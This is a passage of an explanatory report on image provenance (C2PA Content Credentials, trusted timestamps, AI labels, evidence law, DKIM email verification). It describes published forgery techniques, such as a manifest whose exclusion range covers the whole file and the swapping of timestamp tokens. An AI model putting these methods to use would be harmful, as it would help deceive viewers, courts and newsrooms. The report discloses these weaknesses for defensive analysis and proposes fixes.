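Each of the twelve files contained only one candidate's name, and examining it would not have revealed the other eleven. Stevens and colleagues also published a digital signature that is valid for all twelve. A timestamp on their shared MD5 hash would likewise have covered all twelve, even if the timestamping authority had done nothing wrong.

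A critic on a cryptography mailing list objected that no reputable certifier would approve a file with a hidden image in it. Donald (2007), in *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, replied that the point of a hash is to automate the job, and that a certifier who has to read and understand each document has no reason to use a hash. This reply applies even more strongly to timestamps, because the timestamping authority never has the document to read.

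Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, so it doesn't threaten new C2PA files, but it matters for old records whose only date comes from a timestamp token for an MD5 hash.

### A lottery ticket with a valid timestamp

Buchanan achieved much the same effect in 2026 without breaking a hash function. A photograph on Buchanan's website has a trusted timestamp from hours before the EuroMillions draw of 28 August, yet it shows a ticket with the winning numbers. Buchanan admits that the editing is obvious, since the aim was only to demonstrate a flaw.

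The manifest's file hash skips an exclusion range, which normally contains the manifest itself. Buchanan had already found a way to get false claims signed as Pixel photographs. This time, Buchanan photographed a real ticket and wrote a manifest whose exclusion range starts at byte 0 and runs for 3,995,383 bytes, the length of the entire file:

```
file hash  = SHA-256( ticket.jpg, minus all 3,995,383 bytes )
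           = SHA-256( nothing )
```

After the draw, Buchanan changed the numbers on the ticket. A validator that checks the edited file leaves out all of the file's bytes, so it hashes an empty string. The result is a fixed value that anyone can calculate, and it matches the value in the manifest. The claim and its signature haven't changed, so the timestamp is still valid too. None of the validators Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual.

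The timestamp authority was honest and its clock was right. The token showed that a signature existed before the draw, but the signature didn't cover the picture. A forecaster could therefore replace all 1,024 predictions with one file signed this way and fill in the answer later.

An ordinary photographer can't do this with an unmodified camera, because the camera sets the exclusion range itself. But a dishonest signer could stockpile blank manifests with genuine dates and add pictures later, when events made them useful. People want independent timestamps largely to protect against such signers.

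Software can easily reject a file that is entirely excluded from the hash. (C2PA already seems to forbid such a file, since its rules allow the excluded part of a JPEG to hold only the manifest and padding.) Small exclusions are harder to deal with. A JPEG can contain two complete pictures and a few bytes, encoding a length, that determine which one is displayed. If the hash skips those bytes, a forger can switch the pictures after signing. Buchanan points to published MD5 collisions that use similar tricks.

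Buchanan's first idea was to abolish exclusions, but some file formats need them. A PNG file is a series of chunks, each with its own checksum. The checksum of the chunk that holds the manifest depends on the signature, which depends on the file hash. Without an exclusion, the file hash would also depend on that checksum, so the signer could never finish the calculation. Buchanan now recommends that C2PA specify exactly which bytes a signer may exclude in each file format, and require validators to enforce this. That looks workable, but somebody has to write and test rules for every format, and older validators would still accept the old files.

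### Replacing the timestamp on someone else's photograph

Unlike the lottery trick, which needs a dishonest signer, a trick found by Golaszewski and colleagues works on an honest signer's photograph. In C2PA, the signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp. Anyone can therefore remove the timestamp, get a new one for the same signature from a timestamping authority, and attach it. The researchers did this with a test image, and C2PA validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

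An honest authority will only sign the current time, so the attacker can make a photograph look newer but not older. Both tokens are accurate, because the signature did exist by the time each one gives. The researchers' summary of the finding, "Timestamps Can Be Forged or Altered", could wrongly suggest that an attacker can choose any date. In their February talk, Golaszewski and colleagues described the danger as competing timestamps that let an adversary "cast doubt" on a claim.

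That can still do a good deal of damage:

- While the signer's certificate is in date, a deceiver can put a fresh date on an old picture and present it as news.
- If a thief stole Lumen's key in May and someone replaces pier.jpg's March token with one from June, the photograph becomes suspect.
- If someone replaces the token after Lumen's certificate has expired, the manifest stops being valid.

Anyone who kept an original copy can respond with its earlier timestamp token, but people who see only the altered copy won't know that the earlier token exists.

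Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting timestamps into signed assertions. For example, a camera could hash the picture, get a token for that hash, store the token in an assertion and only then sign the claim. Removing or replacing the token would change the assertion and break the signature. This should stop replacement, but the camera needs a connection before it signs. It would also need a second token, for the finished signature, to show later that the certificate was in date. The signature can't cover this second token, because the token depends on the signature. Validators would have to display the date from the assertion and treat the second token only as evidence about the certificate.

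### Keeping a timestamp good for decades

A timestamp lets a signature remain valid after its certificate expires, but the timestamp also depends on a key, a certificate and a hash function that will eventually become unsafe. Haber and Stornetta noted that this is a worse problem for timestamps than for many other uses of cryptography. Payments already made are still good if someone later breaks the payment system's hash function, but breaking a timestamping system's hash function makes every timestamp it has issued doubtful.

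They proposed renewing timestamps before that happens. In 2035, say, an archive could get a new token, made with stronger methods, for its old token from 2026. If nobody could forge the old kind of token in 2035, the old token must be genuine, so its 2026 date is still valid.

Their method contained a mistake, which Bayer and colleagues corrected in 1992. The archive has to timestamp the document and the old token together, because the old token contains only the document's old hash. If the archive renewed only the token, someone who later learned to produce collisions could present a different document with the same hash, and the renewed token would fit that one too. For example, a new token for the MD5 hash of the election predictions would have covered all twelve.

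*MoPS* adds that an archive should keep everything needed to check the old authority's certificate, including the revocation information current at the time of renewal. By 2060 the authority may no longer exist, in which case nobody will be able to ask its server whether the certificate was still valid in 2035.

An archive that misses a renewal can't make up for it later. If the old method fails in 2036 and the archive acts in 2037, the new token proves only that the file existed in 2037. So if Valsorda is right about the suspected weakness in the P-256 curve, archives should timestamp P-256 signatures now, using a scheme based on different mathematics, while most people still can't forge them.

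C2PA has a time-stamp manifest for adding a later timestamp to an existing file. The more immediate problem is that some files stop validating before their first renewal. On 13 January 2025, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot with Microsoft and the provenance company Truepic to attach Content Credentials to the office's images, according to Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025). Golaszewski and colleagues report that one of the pilot's images passed validation that month, but that the same unaltered file failed a year later on both Adobe's Inspect tool and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website.

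The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A trusted timestamp should prevent these failures, so presumably the image either had no timestamp or had one that the validators didn't accept. US law requires election officials to keep certain records for 22 months, and a credential that fails after 12 months would be useless for the last ten.

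## What people conclude from a credential or from its absence

Even when a validator correctly reports that a photograph's signature, certificate and timestamp are valid, a viewer can draw the wrong conclusion. C2PA's supporters expect people to take a credential to mean that the file has a known history, but critics, including Golaszewski and colleagues, worry that people will take it to mean that the content is true. Only experiments with viewers can show which interpretation is more common.

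### How viewers responded to a provenance panel

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe and one at the BBC, and both organisations back C2PA. The researchers showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos, five with a true claim and four with a false one. Two of the false claims accompanied composites of several pictures, and the other two accompanied unaltered media, such as a photograph of a meteor that only appeared to fall into a volcano.

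Participants rated each item on a five-point scale for how much they trusted it and how far they agreed with its claim. The first round used an ordinary feed. In the second, which followed C2PA's design guidelines, each item had an icon that opened a panel showing who had made and edited it. About half the participants saw only intact histories. The rest also saw some marked "incomplete" (someone had edited the file without updating the record) or "invalid" (someone had tampered with the record).

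| Claim | History shown | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Intact, in a feed where all were intact | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| True | Intact, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| True | Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| True | Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |
| False | Intact, in a mixed feed | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| False | Incomplete | −0.66 | −0.86 |
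| False | Invalid | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The panel worked best on composites. When people could see the original pictures, their agreement with the false claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. As C2PA's supporters hope, viewers learned something about the file's history and drew a sensible conclusion from it.

An "invalid" mark lowered trust in honest pictures by more than a point, although only their records were damaged. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. That seems fair, though tampering would give a viewer some reason for suspicion. A record can also fail for innocent reasons, as with the Arizona election image that stopped validating within a year.

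The results for unaltered lifestyle pictures are closer to what the critics fear. Agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points but became no more accurate on average. The set seems to have included one true claim and one false one, so an intact history probably made both a little more believable.

The study has some weaknesses. No group saw the plain feed twice, so simply seeing the posts again could explain part of the change, and only two posts ever had the "incomplete" mark. Comparing participants who saw different versions of one news article avoids the first problem. Those who saw it marked "incomplete" lowered their trust by 0.48 points more than those who saw it with an intact history.

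People also trusted intact items slightly more (by 0.08 points) when other items in the feed had damaged records. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human writing. People seem to judge a label partly by comparing it with whatever else is on the screen.

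### AI labels and the pictures without them

Most platforms show much less than Feng's panel, often just a short label indicating that AI made or changed a picture. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested such labels on 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of image (AI or human-made) and claim (true or false). One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, with the label either missing from an AI image or present on a human-made one.

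Labels on AI images had the intended effect, but it was small. People rejected false claims illustrated with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they weren't. The groups that saw labels were also less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

To combine these effects, the researchers used a standard measure of how well people tell true from false:

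```
d' = z( share of true claims believed ) − z( share of false claims believed )
```

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, and random guessing scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so people did very slightly worse with labels, a difference that is only just statistically significant. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, when it described only how the image was made.

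People's extra belief in false claims that come with unlabelled pictures resembles the "implied truth effect", which Pennycook and colleagues found with fact-checkers' warnings. When some false stories have a warning, readers trust the others more, as though someone had checked them. With AI labels this inference is even less justified, because nobody has checked any of the claims.

A missing label shouldn't even reassure people much that a post is free of AI. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined 400 posts from four platforms, found with search terms such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 deepfakes (about 11% of the posts), meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the deepfakes had a platform label. Among posts without a label, about 7.5% were still deepfakes (29 of 386, treating all the other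 posts as unlabelled).

Other experiments conflict with these results or complicate them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss a study by Altay and Gilardi, who tested AI labels on headlines and found that the labels did not increase belief in unlabelled ones. People may respond differently to pictures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a text article with a representative sample of British adults. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which labels did not significantly affect credibility.

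A label that vouches for content may lead people to check it less. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the fake parts of speech recordings, some of which had a text label affirming a trusted origin. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, but people spent about 32 seconds less on a recording that had one. With so few participants, this result is only suggestive.

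None of these experiments put a "captured with a camera" label on genuine photographs with false captions, which is probably the most important case for signed cameras. Researchers could show the same photographs with true and false captions, add the label at random, and ask separately whether the photograph is real and whether the caption is true. The supporters would be largely right about how people read the label if it raised belief only in the photograph, and the critics would be largely right if it also raised belief in the false captions.

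### Making real pictures look fake, and fake ones real

Young and colleagues describe two "reversal attacks" that exploit the difference between a record and how readers summarize it. In the first, someone who wants to discredit pier.jpg opens it in an AI editing tool and removes a seagull. The tool signs an accurate statement that AI changed part of the picture. A platform then labels the picture "AI-edited", and people dismiss a photo of a real flood.

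In the second attack, someone generates an image of a flood with AI and removes the manifest and the watermark, perhaps by taking a screen capture. They then sign the result with a certificate stolen from a device and add the assertion that a camera captured it.

| Situation | With a short label | With a fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, trivial AI edit | The viewer may think AI made the flood | The viewer sees the original and the edited area, and can judge that only a seagull has gone |
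| AI image signed with a stolen certificate, theft reported | The viewer may see "captured with a camera" if the validator's trust list is out of date | An up-to-date validator shows no result or a warning |
| AI image signed with a stolen certificate, theft not reported | The viewer sees "captured with a camera" | The viewer sees the same false claim in more detail |

In the first attack, every signed statement is true, so a better display can solve the problem. Young and colleagues recommend showing where edits were made and, when possible, thumbnails of the source pictures. Feng's panel is the closest thing to a test of this, and it did help people with composites.

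A better display can't do much about the second attack, because the record itself is false. Young and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful validator may display the false record if the signer is still on the trust list.

It is less clear how many people the first attack would fool. In the third group of Höltervennhoff's experiment, wrong labels on human-made images did not measurably reduce belief in true claims, but each person saw only two such posts, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Hameleers and Marquart found that malicious misinformation warnings can make authentic content less credible, though such a warning is a stronger accusation than an AI label.

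Reading the fuller display also takes attention. Feng's participants asked for quicker, more glanceable ways to judge credibility, and Young and colleagues accept that a social media feed may have no room for the full record. Viewers will usually see only the short label in a feed.

### How much survives an upload

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI generators to four platforms and checked for automatic labels a day later. Fifteen files contained machine-readable signals of AI generation, such as C2PA data, other metadata or an invisible watermark. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

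The publication Indicator had run a similar test earlier in the year, in March according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Indicator's test used fewer generators, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
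| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Platforms miss some files partly because they look for different signals. IPTC explains that Meta AI marks its pictures with a standard metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't check. But TikTok says it reads C2PA data, and in September it still labelled neither of the files from OpenAI, whose output contained that data.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached new C2PA data, while YouTube did so for some files. Other platforms could read a file's credential, display a label and then distribute copies without the credential, so anyone who reposted such a copy would be posting it without its original credential.

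The test covered only AI-generated files from a single account, so it doesn't directly measure what happens to a camera's credential, though the processing that removes C2PA data from one JPEG would presumably remove it from another. The figures may also soon be outdated. In November, X was testing an automated way to detect and tag AI posts (Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). In December, Instagram put more responsibility for labelling on creators (Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*).

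### When a missing credential is evidence

Credentials are still rare on ordinary websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running survey of images mostly from news sites, had found manifests in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two, while none came from a camera maker. Two of the 15 manifests failed validation, one because the file had changed after signing and the other because the certificate had expired.

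In the earlier example of a broadcaster's clips, the weight of a missing manifest depended on k, the share of genuine clips that still carried one. For pictures in general, k is the share that photographers sign (s), multiplied by what Jia and colleagues call durability (D), the probability that a signal survives the journey. If 80% of the pictures someone sees are genuine and no fakes have credentials, the same formula gives these results:

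| Genuine pictures signed (s) | Credentials that survive (D) | Chance that a picture without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 7% |

In the first two rows, viewers should ignore a missing credential. Widespread signing makes almost no difference if platforms keep stripping the credentials. If both signing and preservation become normal, a missing credential becomes a reason for suspicion. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as they see more credentials.

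But these averages can be badly wrong for particular people. In the third row, suppose that witnesses to police violence sign only 5% of their genuine pictures, because they have old phones or fear exposure like the filmmaker in the scenario that Masnick quotes. If fakes are as common among these pictures as elsewhere, an unsigned one still has a 79% chance of being genuine. A viewer who applies the general figure will put that chance at 37% and may dismiss real evidence. The people responsible for the violence could also use the missing credential as an easy excuse, without having to show that anything was false.

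Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results, which could add to the confusion. If a validator displays nothing, the photographer may never have signed the picture, a platform may have removed the manifest, or the validator may have found a record too weak to show. Young and colleagues suggest that if scepticism grows, validators might also display a message that provenance can't be established. Feng's results are a reason to test that message first, since an "incomplete" mark lowered trust in honest pictures by half a point.

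### What product labels claim

Google Messages has shown Content Credentials on Android since September 2026. To see them, a user presses and holds a picture, taps "Info" and scrolls to a section called "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). That name describes the contents of a manifest well and doesn't suggest that Google has checked the picture's subject. The section doesn't appear if there is no compatible credential.

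If the record shows an edit but doesn't specify whether AI was involved, the app displays the message that the picture "may have been edited by AI tools". This message could appear on a photograph that someone has only brightened by hand, and the word "may" would keep it literally true. But if people discount true claims because of an AI label, as they did in Höltervennhoff's experiment, even this tentative wording could do some harm.

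| Wording | What the software or company has checked | What a reader could wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| Google Messages: "How this was made" | The attached record of origin and edits | The record is complete |
| YouTube: "captured with a camera" | A signed C2PA record of capture by a camera | The camera was pointing at a real event |
| Apple: "prove the authenticity of an image" | The sensor's signature, the phone's signature and the time window | The caption is true |
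| Instagram: "AI Info" | Signals from AI tools, or the creator's own disclosure | The claim in the post is false |

The wording of YouTube's label presents a signed claim as an established fact, and YouTube applied the label to Buchanan's forged video. Researchers can make the same mistake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed how people read too much into labels, yet they recommend YouTube's as a positive example and say it appears when C2PA data confirms that the content is "authentic".

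Elsewhere on the product page that Gregory quotes, Apple promises to make it easy to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw", which is closer to what its system does.

Small changes in wording can change what people take a label to mean. Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly associated "AI Generated" with how a picture was made, but took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" as signs that someone intended to mislead. Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info" after users complained that the label had been wrongly applied to their images. The reason given for using AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money.

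A label for pier.jpg could include what was not checked, for example "Signed by a Lumen L1 camera. Caption not checked." It is uncertain whether this would help. Feng and colleagues tried four names for the provenance panel, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant differences in trust or accuracy, but none of those names indicated what had not been checked.

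## How courts, laws and newsrooms weigh a signature

When one side in a court case produces a photograph with a valid signature, the court must decide whether that side has to show that the signature is reliable or the other side has to show that it isn't. European Union law sometimes presumes that the signature is reliable. American federal courts instead offer an easy way to authenticate a file, but leave almost everything else about it open to argument.

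### What European law presumes

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS. It covers electronic signatures, which people make; seals, the equivalent for companies and other organisations; and timestamps. A court cannot refuse any of these as evidence merely because they are electronic, but only the "qualified" versions get special legal treatment. A qualified version requires a provider that a national authority supervises and lists. For a signature or seal, the key must also be kept in a device that meets EU security requirements.

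| Qualified version | Legal effect | What the other side can still dispute without rebutting anything |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The same as a handwritten signature | Whether the signer told the truth |
| Seal | A presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct | Whether the organisation's statement is accurate |
| Timestamp | A presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact | How old the data already were, and what they show |

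Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals* (2024) contains the wording for seals, and Article 41 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* contains that for timestamps. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that the presumption for timestamps applies throughout the EU.

These presumptions can be rebutted, but the regulation mostly leaves the procedure to national law. Germany's code of civil procedure treats a statement with a valid qualified signature as genuine unless facts raise serious doubts that the key's owner made it. French law presumes that a qualified signature is reliable until someone proves otherwise. An opponent might show that a thief had the key, that the certification authority was hacked, or that the timestamp authority's clock was wrong, but it would probably not be enough to say that such things happen.

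Suppose a newspaper puts a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp on pier.jpg, a photo of a flood. A court would presume that the file came from the newspaper, existed by the stated time and had not changed since. These presumptions don't cover whether the scene was real, so someone who thinks the flood was staged doesn't need to rebut them.

A camera's own signature will rarely get this treatment. Article 26 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* requires even an advanced signature, the level below a qualified one, to use a key that the signer can keep under their "sole control". The rule for seals is similar, and Lumen would struggle to argue that it controls a key inside a camera it has sold. C2PA's trust list is also separate from the EU's lists of qualified providers. A Lumen signature would still be admissible, but whoever relied on it would have to persuade the court that it was reliable.

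### What an American court accepts from a hash

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an item in a US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. Testimony such as "I took this picture at the north pier" is usually enough.

Two additions to Rule 902, in force since December 2017, let a party replace an authenticating witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which people normally authenticate by comparing hashes. If the hash of the court's copy of pier.jpg matches the hash of the file on the photographer's memory card, an expert can certify the match instead of testifying.

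The notes to US Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explain that a certificate establishes only authenticity. In their example, the plaintiff in a defamation case has a certified printout of a web page. The defendant can accept that the page is genuine and still deny having written the statement on it. Similarly, a spreadsheet certified as coming from a particular computer may still contain wrong figures.

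The pier's owner might use these rules in a claim against an insurer for flood damage. A Lumen engineer certifies how the camera signs pictures, and a technician certifies that the hashes match. The insurer can still raise several objections:

- The caption "Flooding at the north pier" is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as true. The photographer may have to testify to it. (The picture itself usually isn't hearsay, because a camera isn't a person making a statement.)
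- The camera has a fault like Nikon's, so its record of capture is unreliable.
- The picture is irrelevant because it shows a different day.
- The jury should give the picture little weight, because the owner had a hose and a motive.

In a criminal case, the defendant may have a constitutional right to question whoever made a statement. A trial may also begin years after a photograph was taken, and by then a credential without a timestamp may have expired.

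Lawyers dispute how neatly the rules separate authenticity from reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that one authentication rule, which also calls for "an accurate result", confuses the two. A process can faithfully record whatever someone feeds into it, as the Nikon camera did with the flying pug.

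### Draft rules for AI evidence and deepfakes

The committee that maintains the federal rules has spent three years deciding whether AI requires new ones. It has drafted two, but neither is in force.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI-generated, without an expert to explain it, such as a detector's report that pier.jpg is 98% likely to be a real photograph. The party would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which includes sufficient data and a reliable method. The draft was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer, and drew more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

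Many commenters thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), sets out a new draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, requires advance notice, and normally requires an expert after all. Its explanatory note suggests asking whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, which could be a problem for Apple's secret model for scoring sensor data. The committee chose in May 2026 not to publish the new draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

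The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes, and it would change what a party can presume about an ordinary photograph or recording. It has two steps:

1. The party that calls an item an AI fake must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. An unsupported accusation isn't enough.
2. If that party succeeds, the one offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

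Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is genuine, but accepts that a reasonable jury could put the chance above 50%. Under the present Rule 901(a), the jury sees the video, but under the draft, the judge would exclude it once the challenger has passed the first step.

Furman's report explains that testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a good fake can fool someone who was there. That would make technical records more valuable. For example, a valid Apple reference image would be useful evidence that a picture did not come from a generator.

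It could also make missing records more damaging. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed as possible support for a challenge. They include missing or anomalous metadata, inconsistent timestamps and the absence of the original file. These are sensible grounds for suspicion when a party had the original and can't explain where it went. But social media platforms routinely strip metadata, so a judge who gave much weight to its absence could wrongly doubt witnesses' genuine videos. Brinsa also worries that a file's history usually belongs to a company, and that parties may have to pay or petition that company for proof.

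There is little evidence yet that federal courts need the rule. Brinsa reports that 931 judges, 45% of those asked, answered a survey in January 2026, and only 15 had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed. One response concerned a case in Texas, where an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

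The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in future, and said that watermarks would never be completely reliable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For deepfakes, that may mean keeping a finished draft in reserve, which Furman says is the committee's aim.

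Judges can already deal with baseless claims that everything is fake. Furman cites a 2019 appeals ruling that a trial court had properly excluded a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Similarly, Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that, under new guidance, Canadian judges should judge a claim of fakery by the rest of the evidence. An Ontario court took this approach in 2025, when it accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

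### Laws that require disclosure

Evidence rules apply after a dispute has started, while the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act require companies to attach or preserve information about a file's origin before any dispute arises. California amended its law in October 2025, moving the start date and adding duties for platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
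|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
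| California | Providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users | Embed the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier, and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
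| California | Makers of cameras and phones first produced for sale there from 2028 | Let users embed the maker, the device and the time of capture, and do so by default | 1 January 2028 |

Both laws take technical feasibility into account. The AI Act doesn't prescribe C2PA, so a provider could use watermarks, signed metadata or both. California's law refers to widely adopted specifications from standards bodies, which fits C2PA, though the law doesn't name it. Its rule for platforms may have the largest practical effect, because many platforms now strip credentials.

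Both laws apply whether or not the content is true. Article 50 requires a mark on an honest AI illustration of a real flood, but not on a real photograph of one flood presented as another. A camera that complies with the California law could correctly record its maker, its model and the time while its owner photographed a screen. People who run their own image generators at home may ignore the rules.

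The laws could still reduce careless deception, and they give honest companies a common set of duties. Where regulators require visible marks, Young and colleagues want them to support a single design that people everywhere interpret the same way. They also advise lawmakers to raise requirements gradually as the technology improves, which seems sensible given how often platforms missed AI signals in the September tests.

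### The emails from Hunter Biden's laptop

Newsrooms have no formal rules of evidence, so editors have to decide for themselves how much a signature proves. The Washington Post had to do this with data copied from a laptop that Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, had reportedly left at a Delaware repair shop in 2019. A Republican activist gave the newspaper a portable drive with 217 gigabytes of data, including nearly 129,000 emails. Many other people had already handled the data by then.

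Some of the emails contained signatures that nobody had added with journalists in mind. Mail servers sign outgoing messages under a system called DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, which helps the receiving server reject messages with forged senders. In outline:

```
body hash  = SHA-256( text of the message )
signature  = Sign( mail provider's private key,
                   chosen headers + body hash )
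```

The headers normally include the sender, subject and date. The provider publishes its public key online, so anyone who still has the message and the right key can repeat the check years later.

The Post asked two security experts to verify emails on the drive and published the results in March 2022. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, working with two graduate students, verified 1,828 emails. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, verified nearly 22,000, or about 17% of the emails on the drive, including almost all of those Green had verified.

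Williams got further partly by repairing messages that the laptop's mail program had altered when it downloaded attachments. A repaired message passes the check only if the repair restores the exact text that the server signed, so a pass shows that the repair did not tamper with the evidence.

A passing check gives strong evidence that a provider such as Google handled a message with that text and those headers. A forger would have needed the provider's private key or control of the sending account to fake such a message. The experts could therefore rule out that someone had invented the whole collection. Some providers used 1,024-bit keys in those years, which well-equipped attackers can now break, so a newly discovered email signed with one would deserve more suspicion.

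They could not say the same about the rest of the drive. The checks worked only on incoming mail, because a server adds its signature as a message leaves, so the sender's own copy doesn't contain it. Many other messages were incomplete. Photographs, documents and chat records had no mail-server signatures, and finding 22,000 genuine emails doesn't prove that those files are genuine. Signatures on individual messages also can't show whether someone has deleted others that would change their meaning.

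The drive's history made these gaps harder to fill. People had added folders and files to it after the laptop left Biden's possession, including some after the FBI had taken the laptop. Green and Williams found no evidence that anyone had manipulated individual emails or files, but couldn't rule it out. If the first person to copy the laptop had hashed every file and deposited the list of hashes with someone independent, Green and Williams could have identified anything added or changed later.

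A genuine email can also be wrong. In October 2020 the security researcher Robert Graham verified Google's signature on a 2015 message in which Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to the Ukrainian gas company Burisma, thanked Hunter Biden for the opportunity to meet his father. The signature ties those words to Pozharskyi's Gmail account, but it can't show whether they met, for how long or what they discussed. Joe Biden's campaign said that his official schedules showed no such meeting. To find out, a reporter would need calendars, travel records or witnesses.

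The Post's experts couldn't verify a much-quoted 2017 email about a share for "the big guy" because it had no usable signature. Tony Bobulinski, who had received the email, publicly vouched for it. An editor who accepted only cryptographic proof would have ignored his testimony, although editors still had to weigh it against his own interests.

Prosecutors used the laptop itself at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges in June 2024. An FBI agent linked it to Biden by testifying that its serial number matched Apple's records for his account. Prosecutors didn't use DKIM to authenticate it. The agent's testimony concerned the laptop in the FBI's possession, so it didn't resolve doubts about the history of the Post's drive.

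DKIM signatures may not remain good evidence. In November 2020 Green urged Google to publish its old DKIM private keys, so that anyone could forge old emails and thieves could no longer prove that stolen ones were real. If Google did so, a signature made with those keys would be convincing only if someone had reliably timestamped the message before the keys were published.

### What investigators add

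Investigators usually start with things that a forger of one file doesn't control. For pier.jpg they might compare the railings and rooftops with satellite pictures, look up the tide and rainfall, find other people's footage, and speak to whoever was there. If the sun was out, they can also use shadows. For an upright object on level ground,

```
tan( height of the sun above the horizon ) = height of object / length of shadow
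```

A 4-metre lamp post casts a 6.9-metre shadow when the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. If the sun over the pier was at 45 degrees at the time in the caption, the shadow should have been 4 metres long, so the caption is probably wrong. The sun reaches most heights twice a day and on many dates, so investigators also use the shadow's direction.

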